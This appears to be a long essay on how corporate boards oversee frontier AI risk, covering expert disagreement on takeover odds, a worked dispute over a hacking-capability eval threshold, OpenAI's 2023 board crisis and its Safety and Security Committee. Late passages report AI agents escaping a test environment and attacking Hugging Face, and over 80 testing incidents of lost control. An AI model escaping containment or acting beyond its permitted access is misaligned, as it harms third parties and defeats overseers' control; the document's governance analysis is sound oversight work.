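The forecasts differ partly because they are about different things. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's figures are for very fast progress, which might not end badly. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and that in lectures that month he put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if they build AI as fast as they can. A director who heard "a third", "a half" and "10%" might think Christiano kept changing his mind, but he was answering three different questions. Narayanan's zero is odder, since he also gives a 5% chance that all humans will have replaced their bodies with silicon ones by 2050.

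A board can remove this confusion by asking each adviser to forecast the same event, over the same period and on the same assumptions, but real disagreements will remain. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own improvement with a fixed supply of computing power. Zack Korman, a security specialist, doubts the next step, arguing in Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* that smaller failures will give people time to learn and intervene. Christiano thinks developers' risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

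### Choosing without being an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). A novice cannot check the technical claims of two experts who contradict each other, but Goldman identified five kinds of evidence the novice can use.

One way to choose between experts is to look at how they argue. If one side keeps answering objections and the other keeps ignoring them, a listener has reason to favour the first, even without following every step. But a fluent speaker can win without being right, and Mattis remembered Holmes as "sharp, articulate, committed". On AI risk, a patient director can follow the point Erdil and Kokotajlo dispute and see that both have a reply, so the question remains open.

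Agreement among other experts helps only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to be alarmed if a danger is real as if it is not. One alarmed expert then doubles the odds that it is real. A second who worked it out independently doubles them again, but one who just trusts the first adds nothing. AI researchers read and listen to one another constantly. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that he was already expecting transformative AI sooner when Christiano's interview pushed him further the same way. His agreement is therefore weaker evidence for Christiano's view than an independent expert's would be.

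Directors can use credentials to rule out some experts, but credentials rarely help them choose among the rest. Christiano led safety work at the American government's AI institute and Erdil works at a leading developer, but neither job shows that a person can forecast events that have never happened.

Interests are easier for a layperson to assess, but a board cannot discount every expert who has one, because it would have nobody left to ask. On AI risk, these interests also point in different directions. Product staff with shares gain from a release, while safety researchers gain attention and funding when people are frightened. Christiano's warnings run against OpenAI's commercial interest, which makes them more credible, but he also runs a research centre whose work matters more if he is right. A critic commenting on Christiano's statement about joining the board argued that ties to OpenAI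 had led safety researchers, including the critic, to behave with less integrity.

Goldman was most hopeful about judging experts by their track records. A novice cannot check an astronomer's calculations but can see whether the eclipse arrives on the predicted day. Nobody has a record of predicting AI takeovers, so a board has to use forecasts of AI progress instead. *Paul Christiano*, a description of a 2023 interview, describes his timelines of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 as relatively modest. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as now saying that AI has moved "way faster than I anticipated". His admission counts against people who expected even slower progress, but it does not show that his present estimate is right, since someone whose forecasts were too slow can overcorrect. Christiano had warned in September that his figures were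 not precise or stable, and within ten weeks the one-year figure had roughly doubled.

Together, these cues can expose an incompetent or dishonest adviser. They would have helped Theranos's directors, because Pfizer's opinion and the resignations all supported the same conclusion. On AI risk, the cues rule out some advisers, but the serious experts who remain still disagree widely, and a board has to act despite that disagreement.

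### What the law protects

Gesser and colleagues explain that under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts if the company chose them with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the experts' competence.

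The defence of having relied on an expert does not protect a director who knows that the expert's report is false. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways for a plaintiff to defeat the defence, such as by showing that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, did not rely in good faith, or overlooked something so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent.

But when two competent teams disagree, the statute is likely to protect directors from liability if they rely in good faith on either one, even though at most one can be right. It doesn't help them decide which report to believe, and its protection may lead them to accept the more convenient one.

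### A disputed test result

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete 20% of a set of 50 hacking tasks. A new model, due to launch in two weeks, completes nine, or 18%. The product team concludes that the model is below the threshold. The safety team replies that the model completed 14, or 28%, when given five attempts at each task, and that a real attacker would not give up after one try.

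Both counts are correct, so the teams disagree about what the threshold means. If the framework specifies how many attempts to allow, that settles the question. Otherwise, the directors can decide which test looks more like the danger they had in mind when they approved the threshold, which requires no training in machine learning. They should then write the answer into the framework so that nobody can choose the count after seeing the next result.

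A director can uncover a second problem by asking how much the score might change with a different set of tasks. By the usual statistical standard, nine successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 31%. Even if the product team's count is right, the test cannot show whether the model's true rate is above or below 20%.

The committee should ask the safety team for a written dissent and the product team for a reply, two pages each, and read both unedited. Each team should state what evidence would change its mind. Written arguments reduce the advantage of a persuasive speaker and leave a record for the next dispute. They also prevent a chief executive from leaving the disagreement out of a summary, which is roughly what happened to the warnings at Theranos.

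Next, the committee can order an independent rerun by an evaluator neither team chose. Both teams should agree in advance on the number of attempts and on what would count as crossing the threshold. The evaluator must also test the model the company plans to release, to prevent a substitution like the one at Theranos, which showed visitors its own device while secretly running some of their blood on other machines. A rerun may still not settle the matter. If the model again scored 18% on 200 new tasks, the plausible range would be about 13% to 24%, which still includes the threshold, and using four times as many tasks would only halve the width of that range.

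Before the rerun, each team should state the probability that the model will score 20% or more. Suppose the safety team says 80%, the product team says 30%, and the model does score at least 20%. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1. Lower is better. The safety team scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and the product team scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. One result proves little, but after twenty disputes the directors would have the kind of track record Goldman wanted. That record would cover only test scores, and a team that predicts those well may be no better than anyone else at predicting whether the model will do harm in the world.

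Meanwhile the company needs a default, and for a dispute this close it should be delay. If two more weeks would cost $50 million and a release without the safeguards could cause $10 billion of harm, delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of that harm by more than half a percentage point. If the product team puts the avoidable risk at 1% and the safety team at 5%, the directors can order the delay without deciding who is right. If the product team says 0.1%, the decision depends on which team is right, and the delay allows time for the rerun. The hold should have an end date, or any objector could block a release forever. It should also cover internal use if the model might do damage inside the company.

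All this would take a committee member perhaps six hours, which fits within the earlier time budget of about ten hours a month, provided such disputes don't arise every week.

### Should one director be an expert?

In the worked dispute, members of a lay committee can weigh a delay against a risk, but their greatest weakness is that they might not think to ask how many attempts the model had. A technical director probably would. Theranos had no validation data, and anyone who had run a clinical laboratory would have asked to see it before the launch.

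Gesser and colleagues worry that directors will defer to an expert colleague, but they cite no evidence of how often this happens. The danger is still plausible, and it is worse for AI risk because the experts disagree so much. A committee that simply adopted Christiano's view would take a very different position from one that adopted Erdil's, so the choice of expert director would determine the committee's position before it met.

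But a board without an expert also defers, usually to management, as directors did in the Israeli minutes. Deferring to a colleague who is independent of management is better. There is therefore a strong case for a frontier developer to have at least one technical director, and two who disagree would be better still. The lay members could write down their views before the experts speak, and ask the experts to explain why the teams disagree before saying which they favour.

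Directors also need the right kind of expertise. A surgeon on the board did not save Theranos, because surgeons order blood tests but do not validate the machines that run them. Similarly, a director known for building AI products may know little about testing a model for dangerous abilities.

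## OpenAI to November 2023: a nonprofit board of volunteers

In 2008 Theranos's directors let Elizabeth Holmes talk them out of replacing her. OpenAI's directors went further in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman, announced it publicly and resisted reinstating him for four days. Three of the four directors who removed him were unpaid outsiders with other jobs.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory. After co-founder Elon Musk left the board in February 2018, the remaining directors approved a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity to investors, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The nonprofit's board kept control of the business. Its duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

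David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this kind of duty to the jury in *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial in which Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the charity. He said that a nonprofit has no owners, so its directors serve the mission and may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing it. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, as Piedmont Exedra reports, but this part of his testimony was uncontroversial. Because OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, nobody could vote its directors out, so on paper they were more secure than the board of almost any company.

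### Nine directors, then six

American nonprofits file a public tax return, Form 990, that lists each director's pay and average weekly hours. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 shows nine voting directors. Three were executives: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other six came from outside OpenAI.

| Outside director | Other work | Hours a week, 2022 | Pay, 2022 |
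|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Founder of Quora, a question-and-answer website | 3 | $0 |
| Reid Hoffman | Investor and co-founder of LinkedIn | 3 | $0 |
| Will Hurd | Former US congressman | 3 | $75,000 |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | 3, plus 3 at related organisations | $0 |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre | 3 | $0 |
| Shivon Zilis | Worked for Musk's companies | 3 | $75,000 |

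Three hours a week is 156 hours a year, about half of what NACD reports for independent directors of American companies. Only McCauley, at six hours a week, came close to the NACD figure. The figures for OpenAI's directors are probably rough, since six people with such different lives probably did not all give exactly three hours. They also do not cover 2023, when the directors had much more to do.

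"Volunteers" is also only partly accurate. Hurd and Zilis received their $75,000 from organisations related to the nonprofit, and ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the returns, shows that Zilis received $200,000 in 2020. The outside directors received nothing for 2023.

The nonprofit gave its directors little help. It had two employees in 2022 and spent about $1.3 million. Its secretary and treasurer, the officer best placed to support the board, worked ten hours a week for the nonprofit and thirty for related organisations that the board was supposed to oversee. Those organisations paid $325,000 of his $375,000 salary.

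Hoffman, Hurd and Zilis left during 2023, and the board had not replaced them by November. Their departure made it harder for the outside directors to remove Altman. When the board had nine members, a majority was five votes, so the six outsiders could have removed him even if one of them disagreed. Once it had six members, the three remaining outsiders needed a fourth vote, which could come only from one of Altman's fellow executives.

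### What the directors say they were not told

Toner gave her fullest public account on a podcast in 2024. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* prints the transcript. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. Her best-known example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. She said the directors had no advance notice and that she found out on Twitter.

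She repeated this under oath in 2026, in a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played to the jury. Zilis testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the launch, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's (2026) trial coverage in The Verge. Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, because she has four children with Musk, but she also considered Altman a friend.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, have replied that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair answer to any suggestion that Altman hid a dangerous new product, but it does not explain why the board, which controlled the company, learned of the launch from social media when someone could easily have emailed its members.

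The allegations about safety reviews are more serious. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. In winter 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

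The directors also found out that Microsoft had released a version of a model without the safety board's approval. This was apparently the deployment of GPT-4 in India, which TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. In November 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, and Altman told the board that the model did not need one, according to Toner's testimony in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board.

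A layperson can understand all of these complaints. Schizer told the jury that if Altman had released a model without a review and falsely said none was required, a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. When a lawyer for Microsoft pointed out that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, he answered that he did not need to in order to evaluate a nonprofit board's responsibilities. Defenders of process oversight would say the same. But Toner also said that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, so a model that passed its review could still have been dangerous.

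In another complaint, Toner says Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI has said that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no personal investment in the fund. The nonprofit's system for catching such conflicts was weak because it depended on people reporting their own interests. According to OpenAI's 2021 return, the secretary reminded directors and officers of the conflict-of-interest policy once a year and answered their questions.

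McCauley's testimony was similar but less specific. She described "repeated crisis events" and an atmosphere in which others copied the chief executive's dishonesty. She said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them.

Altman denies this. On the witness stand in May 2026, he would not concede that the board had dismissed him for lying. He attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Musk's lawyer named four former colleagues who had testified that Altman lied, misled or deceived people. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with them. Taylor and Summers have said that they found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. That supports him somewhat, but a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal has a strong reason to be forthcoming with the next board.

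The disagreement over Altman's honesty may never end, because much of it concerns conversations and intentions. For oversight, the most important claim is a narrower one from the former directors, that the board at least twice received wrong information about whether a safety review had taken place or was necessary. The safety board could have settled both questions by sending its written records directly to the directors.

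### Four days in November

The dismissal began with a warning from inside the company. Toner told the court that Sutskever approached her with serious concerns, according to CBS News, and that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single event. On the podcast, she described conversations in October 2023 with two executives who had not felt comfortable speaking up before. They sent the board screenshots and documents to support their claims about Altman. She says Altman was also trying to push her off the board at the time by lying to other directors, after she co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI.

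The part-time directors had received serious bad news through a channel that Altman, the chief executive, did not control, and contrary to theories of managerial hegemony, they did not simply defer to him. They spent several weeks discussing what to do and told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

On Friday 17 November the directors told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Sutskever had supplied the fourth vote. Altman said he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026). The directors also removed Brockman as chairman. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

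The board's decision became unworkable because the people who made OpenAI valuable were free to leave. No court overruled the board, and no shareholder had a vote. According to Taylor, more than 95% of employees asked for Altman's return and the directors' resignation. Many threatened to quit. Toner says employees heard they had only two options: Altman's immediate return with a new board of his choosing, or the destruction of the company. She says some were about to make a lot of money by selling shares, some cared about their colleagues and their work, and some feared retaliation if they opposed Altman and he came back anyway. She leaves out the simplest explanation, that many employees thought Altman was a good chief executive and had heard no convincing reason to lose him.

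Microsoft made the threat to quit believable by announcing that it had hired Altman and Brockman and by offering jobs to other OpenAI employees. A team that moved there might have lost little, because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI with computing power and, under a contract signed earlier in 2023, had invested $10 billion and gained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. Zilis testified that she voted for that contract while she was still a director.

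The board also lost its allies. Murati, who briefly served as interim chief executive, testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another. She still wanted him back because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board's process had been neither trustworthy nor transparent. Sutskever, the director whose warning had started the process and whose vote had completed the majority, signed the petition for Altman's return. The board found another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, who was paid $3,720 for the job.

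Altman would return only if the old board left and a new one took over that was "stable" and "would work with me". He got his job back on Tuesday 21 November, which reversed the old board's one decision of real consequence after four days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Toner points out that Altman did not win everything. He came back without a board seat, which he regained only in March 2024, and the new directors ordered an outside investigation.

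The directors might have made Altman's removal last by choosing a permanent successor in advance, speaking to Microsoft and winning over the senior executives. But each precaution meant telling more people, and a leak could have let Altman block the vote. That risk justified secrecy until the Friday, but not silence afterwards. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" but gave no example, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they could not assess. Three weeks later Toner still declined to discuss the specifics with *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Fortune (2023). Publishing even two documented cases might not have changed the outcome, but it would have given sceptical employees something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares.

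### The outside review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and reported in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary. The lawyers found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, and not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

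The review partly supported each side. According to OpenAI, it found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding is weaker than it sounds, since a board may replace a chief executive without proving misconduct. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Maginative's *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman, Adds Three New Directors After Review* reports that they had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI.

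Toner also said, in December 2023, that the dismissal was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety. But the two are hard to separate, because a board that cannot rely on its chief executive's account of the safety reviews cannot oversee safety, whether or not any particular model is dangerous. The review established that no alarming test result lay behind the dismissal, but not that the directors were getting accurate information about safety. A successor board would most need to know whether they were.

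The new directors commissioned the review, and two of them, Taylor and Summers, ran the committee that oversaw it. They had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some interest in a conclusion that would settle the matter. Toner and McCauley have objected that employees and the public never saw the report, and Zilis testified that the public did not learn what had really happened. Outsiders have only a summary, so they cannot tell whether the lawyers tested the former directors' specific claims and rejected them or considered them irrelevant.

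### What being unpaid changes

Most American nonprofits do not pay their directors. *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (2007), Francie Ostrower's Urban Institute survey of more than 5,000 organisations, found that about 2% did. Unpaid service is attractive for a board that may have to obstruct a profitable business. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had no director's fee to lose when they voted against Altman. OpenAI also stated in a 2020 filing that only a minority of its directors held direct or indirect financial interests.

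Paying directors can make them more attentive, though perhaps not by much. Adams and Ferreira studied meeting fees at American public companies in *Do Directors Perform for Pay?* (2008). Directors were less likely to have poor attendance when the fee was higher, even though it averaged only about $1,000. Attendance is a weak measure of attention, however, because a director can attend every meeting and learn nothing.

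OpenAI's tax return for 2022 shows that Hurd and Zilis each received $75,000 and reported the same three hours a week as colleagues who received nothing. D'Angelo, the only outside director to serve both before and after the crisis, reported three unpaid hours a week in 2022. In 2024 he received $140,000 and reported five, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc* and ProPublica's pay figures. The crisis and the company's growth may explain the increase in hours as much as the pay does. Five hours a week is 260 a year, still below the corporate norm.

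Paying directors can also make them financially dependent, which unpaid service avoids. At $140,000 each, six outside directors would cost $840,000 a year, about two-thirds of the nonprofit's total spending in 2022. In 2024 the directors' pay came from related organisations, not the nonprofit. The amounts are modest for people who have run large companies, but losing $140,000 a year would matter more to a poorer director.

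The directors' lack of a financial stake may also have weakened their standing with employees. OpenAI's staff were about to sell shares, and three directors who stood to lose no money were asking them to risk that sale for the mission. Paying the directors a fee would hardly have changed how that looked, and giving the board its own staff would have been more useful. One lawyer and one analyst working only for the directors could have kept a record of what the board had heard, compared it with the safety board's decisions and prepared a public explanation before 17 November.

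### Where more hours would have helped

Recruiting directors is slow, but with more time the board could have filled its three empty seats. A board of nine could have lost Sutskever's support and still had a majority. The directors could also have built a better case against Altman. WilmerHale's criticisms concern an inquiry that they never completed, and an inquiry is hard to run with three hours a week and two employees. Their haste was partly deliberate, though, because they were afraid that Altman would find out, and a full-time board would have had the same fear.

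The trouble over safety reviews had little to do with the directors' limited time. At three hours a week, they had about 13 hours a month, and a one-page list of the safety board's decisions would have taken a few minutes to read. They needed a standing rule that the list be sent to them directly, and they needed to be told of every major launch. Boeing's directors allegedly had no similar reporting rule before the crashes. The sceptics' point about dependence on management explains these failures better than their point about time.

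More hours would not have made frightened executives speak sooner, either. Toner's two executives came forward only in October 2023, when the directors were already losing confidence in Altman. A director who regularly met senior staff without him might have heard from them earlier, but the executives would still have had to believe that the board could protect them if it lost to Altman. The events of November suggest they were right to doubt that it could.

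Longer hours also would not have reduced Microsoft's bargaining power or kept the employees from leaving. The directors' best chance to protect their authority came before the crisis, when they were considering the $10 billion contract. Even a part-time board could have asked its lawyers in a single meeting what Microsoft could do if the board dismissed the chief executive, and where the staff would go. Neither question requires knowledge of machine learning.

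## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: formal power, part-time members

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 could remove a chief executive, but they had no reliable way to find out whether a model had passed its safety review. OpenAI has since given its nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee the more precise power to hold back a single model. The committee started in May 2024 as an advisory group. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it, including Altman, and added five senior technical and policy staff. That September the board gave it authority of its own. Altman has since left the committee, and its chair is now Zico Kolter, a machine-learning researcher.

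### What the committee may do

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In return for commitments from OpenAI, both attorneys general agreed not to object. The table follows the text OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

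| What the agreement provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds | Whether it can also stop training or an internal test |
| A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | Which actions count, since OpenAI has not published the contract |
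| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | How anyone would know what a director had in mind |
| The committee's chair can observe all meetings of the company's board and receives the safety information its directors receive | What happens if managers tell neither board |
| The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board has the last word in a dispute | Whether the board has asked for any staff for the committee |
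| The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority | Whether the attorney general could prevent a change, since the clause requires only notice |

The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own rules don't require it. In the earlier example of a model that scored 18% against a threshold of 20%, the committee could hold the model back without deciding which team had counted correctly. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School says the deal is meant to give the committee a "pretty active role".

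But a veto over releases does little to prevent harm that happens before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To prevent that, the committee would have had to stop or change the test. The committee may have the power to do that, because its approval right covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", but OpenAI has not said how it interprets those words.

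The notice clause also offers limited protection. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on the company's board, so people who answer for the commercial business could vote to narrow the committee's authority. They would have to tell the attorney general first, which is some deterrent.

### The chief executive's decision

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, leaves ordinary release decisions to management. Stokel-Walker reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision.

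The committee offers more protection if OpenAI must wait for its approval before a release than if it only has a right to object. With only a right to object, the release goes ahead unless a part-time director notices a problem in time. The California agreement describes an approval right, "consistent with current practice", which suggests that OpenAI must wait until the directors are satisfied.

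OpenAI wrote the current version of the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring. As of September 2026, it did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a deployment, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring. An employee who relied on it would not learn that the committee could overrule Altman. OpenAI had said it would review the framework at least once a year. In August, it promised an update, after the attack on Hugging Face and an early finding that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities.

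### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He told the court that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that many other times the committee asked for more information or data before its final review, which also ended up delaying a model. He said the committee had met no pushback.

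Kolter testified under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work. His reference to a "final review" suggests that the committee routinely examines models before release, without waiting for a complaint. The requests for data are close to what defenders of process oversight recommend.

The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. It also does not know whether the extra time led to a new safeguard or only to a longer report. The delays may predate the 2025 agreements. Without knowing how many models the committee reviewed, nobody can say whether two delays is a lot. Kolter also spoke of requesting delays, so his testimony does not show what would happen if Altman refused. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that neither delay mattered much to the company.

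The testimony is also weak evidence about lay directors, because Kolter knows machine learning and may have asked for data that a former banker or general would not have thought to request.

### Part-time members, without known staff

Not For Private Gain is more worried. Five people at two organisations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote its September report. They call the restructuring "a major loss for the public". In the *November update*, written soon after the deal, they judged the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the company's first proposal. They also describe the delays as encouraging.

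Their main complaint is that the committee consists entirely of part-time directors and has no publicly known staff to help it oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for grant-making and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. The complaint relies on a lack of public evidence, however. OpenAI has not published the agreement under which the company supports the nonprofit, and some of the company's employees may spend much of their time preparing material for the committee. But those employees would still work for the managers the committee is supposed to check.

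The critics also object to the overlap between the two boards. When they wrote, all ten Foundation directors except Kolter also served on the company's board. By their count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, another large customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead financial companies that buy OpenAI's services. The report lists no such tie for Kolter.

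Overlap lets directors who sit on both boards hear what the company is planning, but it also requires them to switch loyalties between meetings. Ellen Aprill, a charity law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two states require directors on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps to provide it.

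OpenAI has only partly answered these criticisms in public. Taylor testified in the same trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The critics take this as a sign that OpenAI neglects the nonprofit's oversight role. A more charitable reading is that Taylor was answering a lawyer's question about staff for safety research, which the company does carry out. The OpenAI Foundation said in September that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". In these statements, neither Taylor nor the foundation named anyone who works for the committee.

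The Foundation can afford its own analysts. In March 2026 OpenAI said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in medical research, the economic effects of AI, resilience to AI and community programmes. Ten analysts at $500,000 each would cost $5 million, or 0.5 per cent of that. Under the California agreement, the Foundation's board could require the company to provide analysts free of charge, but it would be better for the Foundation to hire them itself so that they did not depend on Altman for promotion.

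### Christiano joins

The Foundation appointed Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and the committee on 9 September 2026. He can attend meetings of the company's board as an observer but cannot vote.

Explaining his decision, Christiano wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could lower that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said developers could slow down where necessary, publish evidence about the risks and work towards shared standards. He was encouraged that the committee's other members, the board and the company's leaders took the problem seriously. But he said his arrival neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and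 results they can verify.

His appointment also met a deadline. Both states had given OpenAI a year after the restructuring to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. The California text refers to "one current" director, which could have meant moving an existing director off the company's board. But even *OpenAI Report Card*, by campaigners who had earlier complained to the attorney general about the board, accepts that Christiano satisfies the requirement. The campaigners call the appointment the bare minimum and suspect that OpenAI made it for publicity. That may be partly true, though a company that only wanted good publicity could have picked someone less likely to embarrass it.

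Christiano gives the committee a second technical expert and another person who can observe the company's board at work, but the committee is still not a full-time body. He remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. To avoid a conflict, he will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government therefore also loses his help in testing other companies' models.

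### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The committee also depends on the company's own risk assessors, and OpenAI reorganised them that summer. The Preparedness team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. A spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). In both accounts, senior people within existing teams now handle separate risks, and the main dispute is whether a Preparedness team still exists.

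On the worrying interpretation, no single team sees all the risks together, and the people who judge a model now work inside the teams trying to ship it. TNW also gives the case for the change, which is that warnings can pile up in a central risk team while the engineers carry on, and that putting assessors beside those engineers may get problems fixed sooner.

The change makes it more important for the committee to know who combines the assessments. Suppose a model falls just below the thresholds for hacking and for automating AI research. Two specialists could each report an acceptable result, although a model that can do both might be more dangerous than either result suggests. If Jain's office combines the findings, the committee still has one person to question. If nobody does, the part-time directors have to combine them themselves. The *OpenAI Report Card* blames the company for dissolving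 the team just before the attack on Hugging Face. But by the Financial Times' dates, the change came about two weeks after the attack, so it cannot have caused it.

### Who ordered the pauses?

In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities. TNW wrote at the time that the company had not said who made the decision. In September, the Associated Press reported a further pause in training OpenAI's latest models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The Safety and Security Committee may have ordered these steps, approved them or heard about them afterwards.

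If the committee ordered OpenAI to shelve the nearly finished model, that would be far stronger evidence of its power than two delays of unknown length. If management acted alone, the decision would show that Altman and his colleagues can restrain themselves, which is welcome, but the committee exists to act when they don't. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, which is a definite sign of its involvement, but nobody has established what the committee knew beforehand.

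The company's first annual report on its mission should have clarified some of this. The California agreement requires a fully public report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in September, and OpenAI appears not to have published one by late November. The agreement doesn't specifically require the report to cover the committee's resources, but the critics have asked OpenAI to include figures for the committee's funding and personnel, its interventions, and how it learned of safety incidents.

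### What reaches the committee

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the Foundation over the attack, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. His office also says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replies in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the company has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and that the suit singles it out over something every major developer has identified.

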